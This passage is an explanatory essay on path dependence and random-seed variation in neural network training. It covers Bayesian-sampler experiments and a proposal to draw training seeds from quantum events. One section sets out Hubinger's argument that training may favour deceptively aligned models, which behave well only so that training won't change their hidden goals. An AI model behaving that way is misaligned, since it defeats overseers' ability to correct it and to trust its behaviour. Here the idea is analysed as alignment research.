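The experiments so far measured how much training runs differ. A more theoretical dispute is whether a model's final behavior depends on the route it took through training or only on the training set-up.

### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, use the term path dependence for how strongly a finished model's behavior depends on what happened along the way in training. They describe two extremes, which make different predictions about the final model. (A circuit here is a group of weights that together perform one part of a task.)

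| Question | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Do different runs end up alike? | Not necessarily | Yes, very much so |
| What happens to circuits learned early? | They stay until the end | Better ones often replace them |
| Does a test halfway through training predict the final model's general traits? | Yes | Often not |
| What does a forecaster need to know? | The order in which the model learns things | A fixed preference of the training process, such as one for simple solutions |

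High and low path dependence each have advantages for safety. Under high path dependence, a model that is honest halfway through training will probably still be honest at the end, but two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe could get quite different models. Under low path dependence, the laboratories would get similar models, but a change late in training could invalidate the results of earlier tests.

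Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the properties in each column go together, but leave the question open. Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that a run can have some of a column's properties without the others. The BERT models fit the first column fairly well, since they split into two groups and models well inside a group moved further into it. In the experiments on forming questions, however, runs on the original dataset ended up different from one another, as in the first column, but testing them when the training loss leveled off would not have predicted how they would differ.

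Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student at University College London, replied that there is probably no single answer for all of machine learning. Some training processes are clearly path-dependent, as when reinforcement learning succeeds with one seed and fails with another. Low path dependence is harder to establish, because it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically every input. Hebbar and Hubinger also expected the answer to vary by task and architecture, though they guessed that some common factor explains the variation.

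Seed sweeps measure how sensitive a result is to chance, so a result that varies little between seeds can still be easy to change on purpose. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post gave the example of a small network trained with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, then without it. For at least 5,000 more steps, its boundary between the two categories stayed different from that of a network that never had the penalty. A developer might therefore easily produce a result that random starting weights would almost never reach.

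Kirk (2023) suggested in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* that fine-tuning gives inconsistent results when pretraining stopped far from convergence, the point at which further training would barely lower the loss. A model trained for longer should have one set of features that is clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run would use it. This would explain why BERT's fine-tuning runs split into groups and those of RoBERTa, which was trained for longer, did not. But Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, so the length of pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

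### Deceptive models in both cases

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, applies the distinction to models that behave well in training only in order to pursue a different goal later. During training, such a model would act exactly like one that shares its developers' goals, so this is an extreme case of underspecification. Hubinger compares three kinds of model and assumes that all of them fully understand what the developers want:

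- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change it.

If path dependence is high, training will most likely produce a model it can reach in a few steps that each improve performance. Early in training, a model has only rough substitutes for the intended goal. One game-playing agent, for example, learned to move right instead of seeking a coin, because the coin was always at the right edge of the screen. Hubinger argues that perfecting such a substitute, or teaching the model exactly whose wishes to follow, takes many small corrections, each worth less than the last. He argues that extending the substitute into a long-term goal takes a single short change, which immediately gives a model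 that understands its training a reason to do whatever training rewards.

If path dependence is low, only the finished model's properties matter. An internally aligned model has to store a full description of the developers' goal in its weights. A deceptive model can store any simple long-term goal and work out what the developers want as it runs. This extra reasoning makes it slower, but Hubinger expected that to matter little, because training that favors fast solutions over simple ones produces models that generalize poorly. He thought low path dependence was slightly more likely than high, though he allowed that the truth could fall anywhere between them, and concluded that training would favor deception whether path dependence was low or high.

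According to this argument, different seeds don't necessarily give models different values, even when path dependence is high. If almost every training path leads to a deceptive model, a new seed changes the path but will almost always still produce a deceptive model. The seed would decide the outcome only if training could reach two kinds of model about equally easily.

Kirk disputed several steps of the argument. He argued that a long-term goal is useful only to a model that can already plan far ahead, so training might reach an aligned model first. He also argued that a deceptive model has to represent the developers' goal to act on it, and that an aligned model could use the same representation without needing anything extra. After talking to Hubinger, he accepted the argument from simplicity, but only when path dependence is low and simplicity alone determines which model training produces.

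Whether repeated runs could produce an aligned model would depend on how strongly training favors deception. Hubinger expresses the strength of this bias in bits, and was unsure whether it is nearer 10 or 10,000. If each bit halves the odds and runs are independent, a bias of 10 bits means about one run in 1,000 would produce an aligned model. At 10,000 bits, no feasible number of runs would be enough. Even at 10 bits, developers would need a way to recognize the aligned model other than its behavior in training, which is assumed to look the same as a deceptive model's.

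### Training as random sampling

The most direct evidence for low path dependence comes from comparing training with pure guesswork. Suppose someone fills a network with random weights over and over, and keeps only the networks that happen to fit the training data. This procedure has no path at all. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether ordinary training finds the same functions with the same probabilities. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of training in small steps on random batches.)

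Let $P(f)$ be the share of random weight settings that make the network compute the function $f$, and $P(S)$ the share that fit the training set $S$. For any function that fits $S$, guesswork finds it with probability

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of the function given the data. If three in a billion random settings produce one rule, one in a billion produce another, and no other rule fits the data, guesswork will find the first rule 75% of the time and the second 25%.

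In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a small network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run stopped once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images. Sampling random weights until some fit all 10,000 training images would take far too long, so they estimated $P_B$ with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network.

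There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images as even or odd, but the same few tens of labelings accounted for 90% of the probability under both training and random sampling. For the more likely labelings, the two methods' probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Labelings that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples.

Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the sizes of the regions in weight space. Training is more likely to reach a large region than a small one, and if the regions differ in size by hundreds of orders of magnitude, the details of the optimizer hardly matter. They compare this to evolution, which tends to find the RNA structures that the most gene sequences produce.

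The match was much weaker when the differences in size were smaller. After the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability under guesswork but only 24.3% under training. Training still found nearly all the functions that were likely under guesswork, but it also found many that guesswork would almost never produce. The average error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for guesswork.

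This weakness matters most when a seed could decide the outcome. Suppose the optimizer favors rule A over rule B by a factor of ten, beyond what their shares of weight space would predict. If B's share is a million times as large as A's, nearly every run still learns B. If the shares are equal, the factor of ten changes the odds from 50–50 to about 91–9. The sampling argument therefore explains well why nearly all runs avoid absurd solutions, but it is much less reliable for predicting how runs divide between two plausible ones.

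Later work mostly defends weaker versions of the idea. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent with suitable added noise would do so in principle, but only after unrealistically long training. The paper's more realistic version of the idea requires only that the optimizer choose reasonably fairly among weights with low loss.

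Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, find that late in training the weights settle into a distribution that resembles a modified form of the posterior and reflects which nearby solutions the run can reach. If so, the early path could determine the region, and something like sampling could determine the solution within it. This agrees with the earlier interpretation that the weights enter a basin early in training and then move around inside it.

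### Chance without a path

Even a perfect sampler would produce different models in different runs whenever several functions have substantial shares. The probability that two independent runs find the same function is

$$P(\text{same}) = \sum_f P_B(f\mid S)^2$$

If training produces one function in 60% of runs and another in 40%, two runs will match 52% of the time. In the experiment with digits, if 30 labelings had shared 90% of the probability equally, two runs would have agreed on all 100 test images only about 3% of the time. The real shares were unequal, which makes matches more common, but low path dependence in this sense still allows a lot of variation between seeds.

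Among the 100 BERTs, models well inside either group stayed there when training continued. This is evidence for path dependence, because a process that sampled freely would sometimes have moved them to the other group. Hubinger cites the 100 BERTs as evidence for high path dependence because he thinks that something during training must have sent the models in different directions. But the 88–12 split is weaker evidence, because random sampling from two solutions with those shares would also produce it, without any path.

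The evidence Hubinger cites for low path dependence has a similar gap. In grokking, a network relies on memorized training examples for a long time and then suddenly learns the exact rule, which suggests that its early history didn't matter. But in Ootani's experiments, some runs learned the rule and others didn't with the same amount of data. A run that learns the exact rule may well lose every trace of its early history, but chance can still affect whether it learns the rule at all.

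*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the size of a function's region results from its simplicity, since a function's share of the random weights falls exponentially as its description gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit halves the share. If two rules' descriptions differed by 20 bits, the odds would favor the simpler one by about a million to one, and practically every run would learn it. An 88–12 split would correspond to a difference of only about 3 bits. On this view, runs should divide only between rules that are almost equally simple for the network. The BERT figure is only an analogy, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, not random ones.

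More data generally reduces the variation. When Mingard and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images, fewer functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and training matched guesswork more closely. But more data helps only if it distinguishes between the rules in question. For two rules A and B that both fit every training example, the formula for $P_B$ gives

$$\frac{P_B(A\mid S)}{P_B(B\mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

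Training data that fits two rules equally well doesn't change the odds between them. In the earlier example, where every dangerous request in the training data is also rude, adding a million more rude and dangerous requests would leave the odds between "refuse danger" and "refuse rudeness" unchanged. For a sampler that has to fit every example, a single polite but dangerous request with a refusal would rule out "refuse rudeness". Real training doesn't have to fit every example, so it would probably need more than one such request.

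None of this shows that training favors the values developers intend. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* points out that whether a function generalizes well depends on the new inputs as well as the training set. A simple rule can fit all the training data and still be wrong for situations the data left out.

### Three ways a model could have been different

Suppose a developer trains a model with the seed 42, and it refuses polite requests for help with a poison. The claim that its values "could have been otherwise" can mean at least three things:

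- Another seed would have given another result. The model might have complied if the developer had typed 43. This describes how the set-up responds to a different number, and it involves no physical chance, because a 42 written into the code is as fixed as any other setting.
- The same seed could have met different physical accidents. A processor core might have finished slightly earlier and changed the rounding of a sum. In the refusal experiments, same-seed pretraining reruns differed almost as much as runs with new seeds.
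- The developer didn't know what the set-up would produce. Perhaps every seed and every accident would have led to the same refusals, and the only thing that could have gone either way was the developer's guess.

On fully deterministic hardware with a fixed seed, the outcome is settled before the run starts, although training the network may be the only practical way to find out what it is. On ordinary hardware, the same set-up and seed can lead to different outcomes because of physical variations, such as a delay on a chip. It is less clear whether these variations are truly random, since they may have causes, such as heat or competing programs, that someone could in principle predict.

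A single probability can hide the difference between variation across runs and ignorance about the set-up. Let $q$ be the share of runs that would turn out badly under a given set-up, and let $X$ be 1 if the next run turns out badly and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who is unsure of $q$,

$$\text{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{variation between runs}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(q)}_{\text{ignorance about the set-up}}$$

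Two forecasters might both give a 50% chance of a bad model for different reasons. One is certain that half of all seeds produce a bad model, so all her uncertainty is in the first term. The other thinks that either every seed does or none does, so all his uncertainty is in the second term. One training run can't show which forecaster is right, but a few more probably can, because she expects two runs to differ half the time and he expects them never to differ.

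### Seeds from quantum events

Some forum writers have connected chance in neural network training with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of the universe. Each branch has a weight equal to the probability of its outcome in standard quantum theory.

One writer proposed that developers take their seeds from a quantum random number generator, a device that turns events such as the emission of a photon into random numbers. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, different branches would then train different models, and a catastrophe in one branch need not happen in all of them. The writer gave the interpretation a 5% chance of being true, but thought the idea worthwhile because it would take little work or money. Seeding dropout this way would take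 a few lines of code, and an online source of quantum numbers charged about half a cent per request. The writer saw the idea as a backup and worried that it might distract people from other safety work.

A related proposal is to make large decisions by quantum chance. If a catastrophe has a 50% probability in each of two branches, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one branch avoids it is 75%. This calculation depends on independence, which not every quantum choice provides. In an example from the proposal, choosing the color of a house by quantum chance also creates different branches, but the same catastrophe would follow in nearly all of them.

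The same condition applies to seeds. If $n$ equally weighted branches use independent seeds, the chance that at least one gets a good model is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}[q^n]$$

A forecaster who is certain that half of all seeds are bad would put the chance that at least one branch gets a good seed at 75% with two branches and 99.9% with ten. A forecaster who thinks all seeds give the same result, with even odds that it is good, would put that chance at 50% however many branches there are. Quantum seeds would diversify a model's values only if those values depend on the seed.

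The evidence for such dependence is limited. New pretraining runs rarely reversed a model's response in the refusal experiments, and the choice of model mattered more than the seed in the insecure-code experiments. These results suggest that changing the seed would alter the details of a model's behavior much more than its general tendencies. But the experiments didn't test for the hidden long-term goals that Hubinger describes, so such goals might still vary between seeds.

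The branches would probably contain different models even without quantum seeds. In ordinary large training runs, small delays change the rounding, and Kwok and colleagues found in small networks that even tiny early disturbances can lead to a different solution. The writer's assumption that computers are largely deterministic, and that most physical variation disappears in their arithmetic, therefore describes such runs poorly. If quantum events cause some of the delays, a run with a fixed seed already produces different models in different branches. Commenters added that branches would have diverged long before training, for example in who was born or exactly when someone started the run. A quantum seed would probably make the most difference on fully deterministic hardware.

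People also disagree about whether diversifying the branches is worthwhile. It doesn't lower the chance of catastrophe for the people in any particular branch, or raise the total weight of the branches that avoid one. It also makes it more likely that at least one branch suffers a catastrophe. The proposal therefore appeals mainly to people who especially care that some branch survives. One commenter defended a moderate version of this preference, in which each additional good branch counts for less.

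Another forum writer argued that uncertainty about our models of the world contributes more than quantum uncertainty to our uncertainty about how advanced AI will turn out. In the formula above, this means roughly that $\text{Var}(q)$ is the larger term. For example, someone might think it equally likely that 5% or 95% of runs would turn out badly. Ignorance then contributes 0.2025 to the variance and differences between runs contribute 0.0475, so ignorance accounts for 81% of the total.

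The view seems plausible for broad values. Hubinger and Kirk disagreed mainly about which kind of model the training process favors, and much less about how often it would produce each kind. However, no experiment has measured the two terms for advanced AI, and their balance can differ for narrower behavior. If earlier runs have shown that half of all seeds produce a model that refuses a particular borderline request, nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the next run comes from differences between runs.

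Even those differences needn't come from quantum randomness. If a developer types 42 as the seed and trains on deterministic hardware, the result is already fixed, though the developer doesn't know what it will be. Drawing the seed from a quantum device would make the result depend on physical chance, but the developer would be just as uncertain as before about which model they would get.
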